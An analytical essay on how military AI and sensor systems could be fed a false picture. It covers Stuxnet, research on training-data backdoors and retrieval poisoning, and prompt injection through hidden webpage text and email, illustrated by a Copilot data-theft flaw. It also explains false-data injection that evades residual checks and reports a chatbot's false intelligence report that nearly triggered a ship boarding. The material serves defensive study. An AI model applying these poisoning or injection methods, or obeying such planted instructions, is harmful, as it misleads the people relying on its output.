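Stuxnet stayed hidden for more than two years. Somebody submitted a copy of the first version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* says that this version may have been active as early as November 2005 and that it stopped spreading in July 2009. A small Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in 2010, when it came across a later version. That version could spread by itself between computers, using previously unknown flaws in Windows, which made it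 much easier to recognise as an attack. It also still contained the code of the earlier attack, which eventually led analysts back to the first version. Nobody has established how many controllers Stuxnet infected, or for how many hours the operators watched a recording.

According to Langner, only the earlier version used the replay, though popular accounts often credit the later one with it too. The later version raised the centrifuges' speed by a third for fifteen minutes and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop. During these attacks it suspended the plant's own program, so any display would have kept showing its last value. That value would have looked right because the speed is normally constant. The attackers had no way to falsify the sound of the centrifuges, and Langner points out that the staff could have heard them slow down and speed up again if they had taken off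 their ear protectors.

The best evidence of damage also concerns the later version. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. They call Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. Symantec considers it unclear whether the version with the recording succeeded, and takes the change of method as a sign that it had not done everything its makers wanted.

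Stuxnet is good evidence that a state could create a false picture of one industrial process, but weaker evidence of what that picture achieved.

### Did Israel falsify the Syrian radar picture?

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged "very likely" to have been a nuclear reactor. They flew past Syria's air defences and back without losing an aircraft. A popular explanation is that Israel had broken into the air-defence network and fed it false data. If true, this would be the closest any real military operation has come to the Matrix scenario, so the sources for the claim matter.

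*Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (ABC News, 2007) reports an early version of this claim. Unnamed people in the American aerospace industry and unnamed retired military officials indicated that Israel had used something like Suter, an American system developed by BAE Systems. They said Suter sends data into an enemy's antennas, lets its users see what the enemy's sensors detect, and can insert false targets and messages. They were describing what the equipment can do, and ABC News said that nobody knew which methods Israel had combined in the raid.

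*U.S. Electronic Surveillance Monitored Israeli Attack On Syria* (Akel, 2007) summarises the fuller account that the trade magazine Aviation Week published in November. Unnamed American intelligence analysts said that Israel first struck one radar site near the Turkish border with electronic attack and precision bombs, and that all of Syria's air-defence radars then went off the air until the raid was over. They also claimed that Israel had penetrated the network from the air and through links between computers. One specialist mentioned "diversions and spoofs" of the Syrian command system but gave no details.

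Many later accounts add little independent evidence, because much of the story goes back to a few anonymous Americans who talked to Aviation Week. *Israel's Cyber Shot at Syria* (2007) reposted the magazine's report. Airforce Technology, a trade website, credited the magazine when it wrote that the radar network "crashed". CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, mentions phantom targets, citing Airforce Technology. Israeli defence officials admitted in October 2007 that their air force had made the raid, and the defence minister formally claimed responsibility in 2018. As for the method, the Israeli officials in Aviation Week's account confirmed only that their forces could carry out network attacks.

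Even if every word from the analysts is true, radars that go off the air are an outage rather than a false picture.

There are also more ordinary explanations. The analysts said that the attack included brute-force jamming, and that Syria's defences were centralised and relied on a few dedicated radio networks, so damage at a few points might have disabled the rest. The Jerusalem Post reported a theory that Syrian politics had made the country's new Russian-made defences less effective. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Was That About Syria's “Lethal” Air Defenses?* notes that the defences also proved worthless against a later Israeli strike on a weapons convoy. They may simply have been bad, although Israel could have used the same secret method twice. An intrusion of some kind is plausible, but it remains unproven that Syrian officers saw a false radar picture.

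### In transit, in storage, in the model

An intruder can attack a military AI system at several points. The targets listed in The Forge are sensors, communication links, and the places where forces store and label data. The model that interprets the data is another target. On the strait, attacking each of these would help the landing ship in a different way.

Data in transit are moving from one machine to another, for example along the cable from the coastal radar to headquarters. The intruder has to change each message as it passes, every few seconds, for as long as the ship is at sea. The garrison can protect the link with digital signatures, which reveal whether a message has changed since the sender signed it. But signatures don't help if the intruder controls the computer that signs the messages. At Natanz, the plant's own controllers sent false readings from a recording, so signatures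 on the messages to the control room would have shown those readings as unaltered.

Stored data are easier to falsify in one respect, because a single change persists. An intruder could add the landing ship to the list of vessels that nobody may attack weeks in advance, and it would take only one line. But because the line stays there, a clerk in the garrison who compares the list with last month's backup will see it, unless the intruder has changed the backup too.

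An intruder who changes the model leaves the incoming data accurate but causes the software to misinterpret them. He could replace the model with an altered copy or plant false or crafted material in its training data. The second method, called data poisoning, may not require him to enter the garrison's network. Its most useful result for a deceiver is a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a chosen trigger appears.

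Suppose someone slips pictures of landing ships with a yellow band across the deck into the training set, labelled "freighter". The model learns what landing ships look like, but also that a yellow band means freighter. It does well when the developers test it on pictures without yellow bands. Months later, a real landing ship sails with a yellow band, and the model labels it a freighter. The calculated patches in RAND's drone trial became less effective with distance because they depended on fine detail, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose a large, plain trigger.

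But he has to reach the system twice, once during training and once when it matters. In between, he may be unable to tell whether the rule is still there, because the garrison could have retrained or replaced the model.

### How 250 documents planted a rule

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. An attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below to supply 0.1 per cent of the text for a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words).

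Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and ran every combination three times.

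The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the largest model, against 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model on its standard amount of data. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. This is probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the rule. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples.

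The models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise. The trigger did not make them produce a particular false statement, reveal a secret or recommend anything. Gibberish is nearly useless for the Matrix scenario, because a commander whose intelligence summary turned into nonsense would know that something was wrong.

Two further experiments came closer to what a deceiver would want. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, a controlled but obvious change. In the other, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trigger then made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Souly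 and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and others, in which about 100 examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. A deceiver on the strait would want the opposite effect, so that the model always treated a certain ship's name as harmless.

Several things could still defeat such an attack. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also did not test complex behaviour, such as an agent that takes harmful actions only in a certain situation. Teaching a model to play down one country's ships, plausibly and only at the right time, may take far more than 250 documents.

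The danger to a military system depends on where its training data come from. Anyone can put 250 pages on the public web, and a force that adapts a commercial language model also takes on whatever the developer collected from it. A classifier trained on the force's own secret radar images is a harder target, because the attacker needs an insider, a careless contractor or a way into the place where people label them.

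### When is a quiet falsehood worth more than an outage?

An intruder who can quietly alter data can usually also do something more destructive, as Zhang and colleagues assumed when they limited their RAND study to physical tricks. They did not say that intruders would prefer destruction, but if they do, intruders are unlikely to bring about the Matrix scenario.

Natanz suggests that an intruder might not do as much damage as he can. According to Langner, the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller by letting the pressure keep rising, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock, so Langner estimates that destroying every running machine would have delayed it by no more than two years, which is how long he thinks Stuxnet delayed it. The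 slower method also made the engineers doubt their own competence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) adds that the first version attacked only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a section of the plant, which could have done a lot of damage without making the operators suspicious. These motives are inferred from the code, since its developers have not explained their choices.

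A rough sum shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an outage would blind the garrison for two days before its engineers restored the network, and a quiet falsification would be worth a tenth as much to the enemy each day:

value of the outage = 2 days × 1 = 2

value of the falsification = days undetected × 0.1

The falsification overtakes the outage after 20 days. It gains from a victim who repairs things quickly and checks them rarely.

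The sum counts every day equally, but in war some days matter more than others. If the landing ship needs six hours to cross, blinding the garrison for those six hours may help the attacker more than a year of small errors. The Israeli aircraft over Syria needed only one night. Causing an outage also requires less knowledge of the victim's software than introducing small errors does.

But an outage cannot make the victim act on the enemy's behalf. If an intruder wants the garrison to sink a hospital ship, or to send its only patrol boat to the wrong end of the strait, he has to leave the screens working. He can also combine the two methods by making the screens show nothing unusual while the fleet loads, then switching everything off when it sails.

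The main alternative to deception may be spying rather than destruction. Many intruders in military networks may decide that reading the enemy's data is more useful than falsifying it. An intruder who can change data can usually read it too, and each change risks a discovery that would end the spying. The Allies read German ciphers for years and carefully protected that secret. According to CCDCOE's entry on the Syrian raid, Israeli intelligence reportedly used a hidden program to copy photographs of the reactor from a Syrian official's laptop. That intrusion only copied data, and it gave Israel the reason for the raid.

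### Does AI add a new kind of weakness?

Stuxnet did not depend on AI. This fits the view of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, whose *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that the vulnerabilities AI gives military systems are not different in kind from existing cyber risks. An enemy can steal a model, poison its data, blind its sensors or cut its cables, and all of these attacks have older equivalents. But interference does more harm to a force that relies on AI to see and decide. The think tank considers people the most vulnerable part of the system, since they fall for fraudulent messages and lose skills that they hand over to machines.

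Waltzman and Szayna (2019) took nearly the opposite position in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*. They wrote that a conventional security breach means someone got in without permission, while an attacker can deceive a learning system just by showing it something. In one experiment, turning a revolver in a picture made software label it a mousetrap. They also argued that operators cannot be sure a system learned what they meant it to learn.

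The first of these arguments is less decisive than it looks, because decoys have always deceived systems by showing them something, and radar operators have faced false echoes since the Second World War. The second is stronger. An expert can in principle find and read the code of a malicious program, as Langner did with Stuxnet, but a backdoor in a model is spread through millions or billions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. The Atlantic Council is probably right that AI adds little when the target is data in transit or in storage, but the old weakness has at least become much harder to inspect when the target is the model.

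The Atlantic Council warns that as systems get more complex, it becomes hard to tell foreign interference from ordinary failure. Iran had that problem with its centrifuges, which broke so often that a few more failures did not prove sabotage. Sabotage would be similarly hard to detect in a classifier that normally mislabels one ship in ten.

### Has AI made it cheaper to get in?

Langner thought Stuxnet needed the resources of a state, mainly for intelligence, infiltration and testing. AI should reduce some of this labour. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI agents by having them attack simulated company networks. In 2026, the best agents carried out long attacks on their own and in some attempts took over the whole network. Work that once required a team of specialists for each target may therefore soon take much less of their time.

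Those test networks are easier to attack than a defended military one. They contain weaknesses for the agent to find, nobody is watching for intruders, and the agent loses nothing if it sets off an alarm. A military network may have no connection to the internet, run unfamiliar equipment and have staff whose only job is to notice strange behaviour. The tests also end when the agent has control, but an intruder who wants to falsify a picture must then stay unnoticed for weeks while changing data that people use every day.

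Stuxnet's makers needed centrifuges to practise on, and easier hacking would not have supplied them. A military AI system may be an easier target than a uranium plant in this respect, because an intruder who steals a copy of the model can test false inputs on his own computers until one produces the answer he wants, without sending anything to the victim. He would still have to guess what the garrison's other sources were reporting that day.

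## Can false reports mislead AI systems that analyse intelligence?

An adversary who cannot get into the garrison's network can still publish a web page, and its content may end up in the summary that a language model prepares from the analysts' reports. In experiments, five planted documents among millions were usually enough to change a model's answer to a chosen question. But in the most serious public case so far, a chatbot misled the US military in 2026, apparently without enemy involvement.

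### How a language model answers from documents

A language model's training text contains nothing about a ship that left port this morning. Developers therefore add a search step, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts each document into passages and turns every passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question, then scores each passage:

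similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list and d is the passage's. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so a perfect match scores 1. The program places the few highest-scoring passages next to the question, and the model uses them to write its answer.

Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "What is the *Blue Heron* carrying?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), and a genuine customs record that covers many ships becomes (0.28, 0.96). The record scores 0.8. An adversary's page that opens by repeating the question gets almost the same list as the question, so it scores close to 1 and ranks above the record. This happens even if the page is false, because the score measures only how well a passage fits the question.

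Many of the documents come from people the garrison has no reason to trust. The people who load a ship write its manifest, and shipping companies describe their own vessels on their websites. Commercial analysts also depend on such material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a Chinese firm, Jing'an, which boasted that it had located more than 100 US warships by cross-checking open ship and flight data for a few days. Whether or not this is true, anyone who repeated the phantom-warship trick of 2021 could put false ships into such an analysis without access to the firm's computers. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of how China's military uses generative AI for intelligence, warns that the same technology can make open sources less valuable, and that Chinese counterintelligence could use it to do this.

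### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim was false and had come from a chatbot.

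According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's story, an analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

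Commanders treated the report like any other. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely. They called off the operation after discovering that a chatbot had supplied the finding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war."

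CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not give its destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has established whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Pentagon did not comment.

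The story also picked up errors as others repeated it, without any enemy planting them. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* called weapon components "nuclear arms" in its headline, and Probasco and Bresnick wrote that the components were supposedly going to Iran. A chatbot that searched for the incident now would find many articles that broadly agree, but nearly all of them depend on one CNN story.

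### What the case tells a deceiver

None of these accounts mentions that an adversary was involved. The chatbot may have invented the finding from accurate documents, which would make this an ordinary AI error, usually called a hallucination. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone can cause such an error on purpose.

The case shows how far a false finding can spread once it is inside the system. One analyst's question was enough to get aircraft into the air, so a deceiver would not have needed to falsify a radar track or a satellite image. The standard format also hid where the finding came from. Readers might have asked for evidence if they had seen the finding in a chatbot's answer, but they were used to trusting documents in that format.

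To repeat the effect deliberately, an adversary would need to know that somebody was going to ask about a particular ship and roughly what they would ask, and to have the false documents in place beforehand. It might get good feedback, since it could watch the aircraft take off. A third country could also use the method to set two rivals against each other by planting evidence about one rival's ship.

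Officials would probably not make this kind of check when an error makes a threat look harmless. They looked again because they were about to board a Chinese ship, and people are careful with decisions like that. If the chatbot had instead described real weapon components as farm machinery, nobody would have launched aircraft, so officials would have had no reason to look again. Likewise, a false report that the landing ship in the strait is a freighter would probably never be checked this way.

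One case also cannot show how common such errors are, though CNN's sources said that similar ones had happened before. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the department's AI service, GenAI.mil, and sent it tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a false claim in a formal report, there would be tens of such reports. An adversary's planted claim could go unrecognised among them, because investigators might mistake it for another hallucination.

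### Five documents among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted false passages in the collections that AI systems search before answering questions. They used public collections containing millions of passages. For each test question, which had a known answer, they picked a false answer and had a language model write five short passages supporting it. Each passage also included text to make the search step rank it highly. In the simplest version, this text was the question itself. The systems then gave the chosen false answer about 90 per cent of the time.

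The simplest version of the attack required no access to the model or the search software. It also took effect as soon as the passages were in the collection, whereas someone who poisons training data has to wait until a new model is trained.

Five planted passages can mislead a system even in a collection of millions, because the systems normally read only the five best matches and the planted passages could take every place. When the researchers let the systems read more passages, the attack worked less often because genuine ones were included. The risk depends on how many good documents exist on the same narrow subject, and hardly at all on the size of the collection. There are thousands of documents about the Suez Canal, but there may be only three about the cargo of one freighter, and five false ones would outnumber them.

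These were factual questions with short answers, and the models are now old. A newer model may be better at detecting that a passage conflicts with the others, but it cannot detect a conflict with a document that the search step left out. The researchers also knew the questions in advance. An adversary would find it hard to predict the questions about the Chinese ship, but much easier on the strait, where the garrison asks the same thing about every approaching vessel.

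### Instructions hidden in the material

A planted document can also contain text written so that a language model reading it treats it as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. The signs that misled robots' cameras were a visual form of prompt injection. In an intelligence system, a page on a shipping company's website might include an instruction for any AI that summarises it to leave out a vessel's military owner. A person might never see the instruction if its text were the same colour as the background.

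This works because a language model receives the analyst's request and the retrieved documents as one stretch of text. Developers train models to follow the request and treat the documents only as information, but models learn that difference from examples, and nothing in their design enforces it.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, those instructions could make Copilot send private data out of the company without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

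That attack was designed to steal data rather than falsify an answer, but it worked on the same mixture of outside and private documents that the analyst's chatbot used. A secret network that imports open material and sends nothing back would block the theft but would not stop a hidden instruction from changing the summary.

Defences have often proved weaker than they looked in their designers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

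Models themselves have become more resistant. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test with strong prompt injections. A single attempt succeeded about one time in 20, but with ten attempts the attacker succeeded about a third of the time. If the attempts were independent, the expected figure would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

so most of the increase comes simply from trying again. Newer models may do better.

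Unlike an attacker in a laboratory, someone who plants text for a secret military system usually cannot see whether an attempt has worked, so he cannot adapt his attack to the system's defences as Nasr and colleagues did. He can spread ten versions over ten websites, but each failure leaves a hidden instruction that an analyst might find. An instruction to conceal a ship's owner is much harder to explain as an innocent mistake than a misreported cargo.

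### Filling the web

An adversary who doesn't know what questions the victim will ask can try to plant answers to all of them. A pro-Russian network called Pravda runs about 150 websites, which published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 with 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites.

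The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Some of NewsGuard's prompts took the false claim for granted or asked for an article promoting it. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mainly when reliable sources had written little about the subject. On this evidence, flooding the web is a poor way to change what a chatbot tells people about a well-reported war.

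However, military intelligence often concerns subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Few journalists write about a freighter's last three port calls or who owns a warehouse near a pier, so the lower figure may understate the danger for such subjects. Both tests used public chatbots from 2025, so they don't show how a system with secret sources would have answered.

### Images and voices

There is less evidence on fabricated satellite images. Krohley warns that AI can create pictures of military deployments that never took place, but he describes no case in which such a picture misled a military system. The 2021 work on deepfake geography showed that satellite images can be faked, and the tools have improved since.

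A false image has to agree with things its maker may not think about. A crane 40 metres high casts a shadow of

40 m / tan(40°) = 48 m

when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, but only 23 metres when the sun is at 60 degrees. If someone pastes a crane from a noon picture into a morning one, software can measure the mismatch. The tide, the weather and the satellite's orbit allow similar checks. A careful forger can get all of these right, but he still cannot change the picture that another company's satellite took an hour later.

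How a fake satellite image arrives probably matters more than how good it is. If a force receives digitally signed pictures directly from the satellite operator, a forger has little chance unless he breaks into the operator's network or the force's own. But if a fake appears on social media, several websites may describe the ships in it. The garrison's language model may then retrieve only those descriptions, without the image itself, so it can't check details such as the shadows for signs of forgery.

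Forged recordings have already reached senior officials. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a State Department cable which said that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, on the messaging app Signal. An American official said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

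Cloned voices can be convincing. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that human listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly recognised a voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Intelligence software can also lose the evidence that a voice is fake. If one program transcribes an intercepted call and another summarises the transcript, the second program receives only the words, without any flaws in the cloned voice.

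### Data as a target, and the case for going to look

Probasco and Bresnick argue that armies will increasingly attack data because their opponents depend on it. A decision-support system generally becomes more useful as it takes in more data, so forces have a reason to combine their own secret material with commercial and open sources. Each added source also gives an adversary another route into the system. If each source has an independent 2 per cent chance of containing planted material, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with five sources and about 64 per cent with 50. These figures measure exposure rather than the chance of being deceived, because more sources also allow more cross-checking.

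They also argue that such deception can harm others. An attacker may intend only to fool a targeting system, but the data he corrupts may also guide businesses and help protect civilians. For instance, false shipping records could mislead insurers and port authorities, and an opponent with a false picture might attack something the deceiver never wanted attacked. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases, and Jing'an works from open data. A country that fills public sources with false ship positions to mislead such systems may also confuse its own analysts. These risks should discourage some attacks, although they matter less to a state that wants general confusion.

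Probasco and Bresnick's example of the Chinese ship supports only part of this argument. It illustrates the risk of combining different kinds of data, as they intend, but nobody has shown that any of the data were corrupt.

Krohley expects open sources to become unreliable. He argues that AI agents can now run thousands of false accounts, each with its own history, and can approach one officer through several seemingly unrelated channels. He wants the US military to use its own agents to find and filter this material. He doesn't think that will be enough, so he also wants people on the spot to supply "ground truth". Armies have long treated soldiers as sensors that collect data. Krohley would train them to interpret what they see and report it in a consistent form that AI systems can use, with academics working beside them. Otherwise, he warns, better software will give commanders a growing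 illusion that they understand a place.

Krohley offers no measurements of how much false content reaches military systems, and the results on the Pravda network suggest that quantity alone may achieve less than he fears. Human reports can also mislead. They led the Germans to believe in Patton's fictitious army, and KGB agents filled VRYAN with bogus reports. Krohley's proposal is stronger where it relies on a force's own people, who can go and look and have less reason to lie than a paid informant.

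Checking a report in person is sometimes dangerous. The surest way to learn what the Chinese ship was carrying was to board it and open the containers, but that nearly caused a confrontation, which officials avoided by examining the report instead. An observer at the port where the ship was loaded might have confirmed the cargo at much lower risk, but only if someone had thought to place one there weeks earlier.

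In August 2026, a special operations leader gave a warning similar to Krohley's, according to *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026). CNN's story about the ship appeared four weeks later. In that case, the false report had come from within special operations.

### Would secret sources and provenance checks have helped?

Intelligence services, however, do not believe everything they read online. They have secret sources in which an adversary cannot easily plant false reports, and they can check where a document came from and who has changed it since (its provenance).

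The chatbot in the ship case had secret sources and still got the cargo wrong. It may have misread them, or they may have been too vague to contradict the mistake. Bayes' rule shows why vague sources offer little protection. Suppose a given ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying weapon components, and planted documents seem 1,000 times more likely to exist if it is carrying them. The documents raise the chance to about 50 per cent. An intercepted call that is twice as likely when the cargo is innocent lowers it only to about 33 per cent, while a call that is 100 times more likely lowers it to about 1 per cent. A secret source therefore protects the victim only if it bears directly on the false claim, and most intercepts about a cargo ship probably concern fuel, crews and arrival times.

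Secret material can make a false claim more persuasive. An officer who sees that a finding draws on signals intelligence may assume the intercepts support it, even if they only mention the ship's name.

If the claim about the cargo had carried a link to the passage cited for it, a reader could have compared the two. Such links would catch most invented findings. They would not catch a planted document that supports the false claim, unless the reader also asked who had published it and whether anyone else could confirm it. Checking the origin of the finished report would not have helped, because it really did come from an analyst at Special Operations Command. Signatures on the underlying documents would have shown that nobody had altered them, but the chatbot's conclusion could still have been wrong.

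Such a record should also include dates. Three US senators have asked for an investigation of a strike in Minab, Iran. According to public reports, an AI targeting platform used in the strike relied on outdated geographical data. An outdated map can mislead a system without being forged, and a signature would still confirm that the map was genuine.

Such checks take time, and veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. US officials also said that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. The senators want inspectors general to have unrestricted access to both cases and to publish more of what they find, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Those findings might show whether the intercepts about the Chinese ship were ambiguous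 or whether the chatbot's output did not reflect their contents.

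## How many sources must be falsified before the whole picture is wrong?

Access to secret sources did not stop the chatbot from misidentifying the Chinese ship's cargo. Extra sources help only if the software combines them well and an enemy cannot falsify too many of them. In the simplest theory, software can still produce a correct picture when fewer than half of its sources are false. Real systems can fail with far fewer false sources, because a force may have only two or three sources on the point an enemy cares about, and those may rely on the same feed.

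### Five readings of one distance

Suppose the garrison has five readings of the landing ship's distance from its shore, and the enemy has falsified two of them:

9.8, 10.1, 10.2, 25 and 25 km

The mean is 16.0 km, a distance that no source reported. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 10.2 km, which is about right. If the two false readings were each 2,500 km, the mean would rise to about 1,000 km, but the median would still be 10.2 km. An enemy who falsifies two readings can move the median only between 9.8 and 10.2 km, the lowest and highest of the true readings.

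If he changes the 9.8 to 25 as well, the readings become 10.1, 10.2, 25, 25 and 25 km, and the median jumps to 25 km.

The garrison then has the wrong distance, but two of its five readings differ from the other three by about 15 km. Anyone who saw all five would know that something was wrong, though not which group to believe. Three false sources are therefore enough to produce a wrong answer, but the enemy has to falsify all five to hide the disagreement, as the Matrix scenario requires. If the software displays only the median, three are enough for the Matrix scenario too, because the commander never sees the disagreement.

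### When the sources measure different things

The garrison's sources do not all measure distance. Control engineers study the general problem under the name secure state estimation. The "state" is the list of numbers that the software wants to know, such as a ship's position and speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe the problem with two equations:

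next state = A × present state

readings = C × present state + false data

A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The false data are zero for an intact sensor and can take any value for a sensor under attack. A system is observable if only one state fits its readings over time. For example, a radar that measures only position can make a ship's speed observable, because two positions a minute apart give the speed.

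*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that when an enemy may have falsified up to s sensors, software can always recover the true state if and only if the system stays observable after removing any 2s sensors.

The number is 2s rather than s because the software can't identify which sensors are false. Suppose s is two, and the readings from all but four of the sensors fit a ship at either 10 km or 25 km. The enemy makes two of those four report 25 km, while the other two correctly report 10 km. Either the ship is at 10 km and the first pair is false, or it is at 25 km and the second pair is false. Both explanations require two false sensors and fit the remaining readings, so no calculation can determine which is true.

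Software therefore can never be sure of recovering the state once half or more of the sensors are false. With p sensors, it can tolerate at most the largest whole number below p/2, such as two out of five or one out of four. Fawzi and colleagues show that "almost all" systems reach this limit, but their result applies to matrices whose entries could be any numbers. In real systems many entries are zero, because most sensors measure only a few things, so the result may not hold for them.

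In the strait, all five sources may be able to show that a ship is there, but perhaps only three can show whether it carries troops: the satellite image, the radio traffic and the analysts' page. If the enemy falsifies two of those three to indicate that there are no troops, the majority will be wrong, and the radar and AIS cannot correct it. The count should therefore include only the sources that bear on the particular question. A force could have hundreds of sensors but only two that bear on the question that decides whether it fires.

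Watching for longer helps only up to a point. If the state consists of n numbers, rounds of readings beyond the nth do not raise the number of false sensors the software can tolerate, according to Fawzi and colleagues. A ship's position and speed in two directions make four numbers, so the limit is four rounds. An enemy who controls a sensor permanently can keep its readings consistent with the false track.

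The proofs also assume that the system is linear, that the enemy always attacks the same set of sensors and that intact sensors have no errors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the 2s condition guarantees exact recovery only without noise. With noise, the method in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) guarantees detection only of attacks above a certain size, which grows with the noise. Smaller attacks may go undetected, as the yacht's slow drift did. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019), Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues derive a stricter condition for an enemy who also alters the commands a system sends to its own machinery, which would matter more for a drone than for the garrison's map.

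Even when the condition holds, the best possible method can be impractical. It looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. With 50 sensors and ten false ones, there are about ten billion sets of ten to consider, and no fast method is known for the general problem. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose an easier calculation that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors. It is faster but usually loses some of the guarantee.

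### False readings that agree with each other

An enemy with few sensors can choose false readings that fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked out how. A grid's control centre estimates the condition of the network from its meters, using the model

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state, e is ordinary measurement error, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual is too large, the software raises an alarm.

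Now the attacker picks the error c that he wants in the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has shifted by exactly c, while the residual is the same as before. If the original readings would not have set off the alarm, the false ones won't either.

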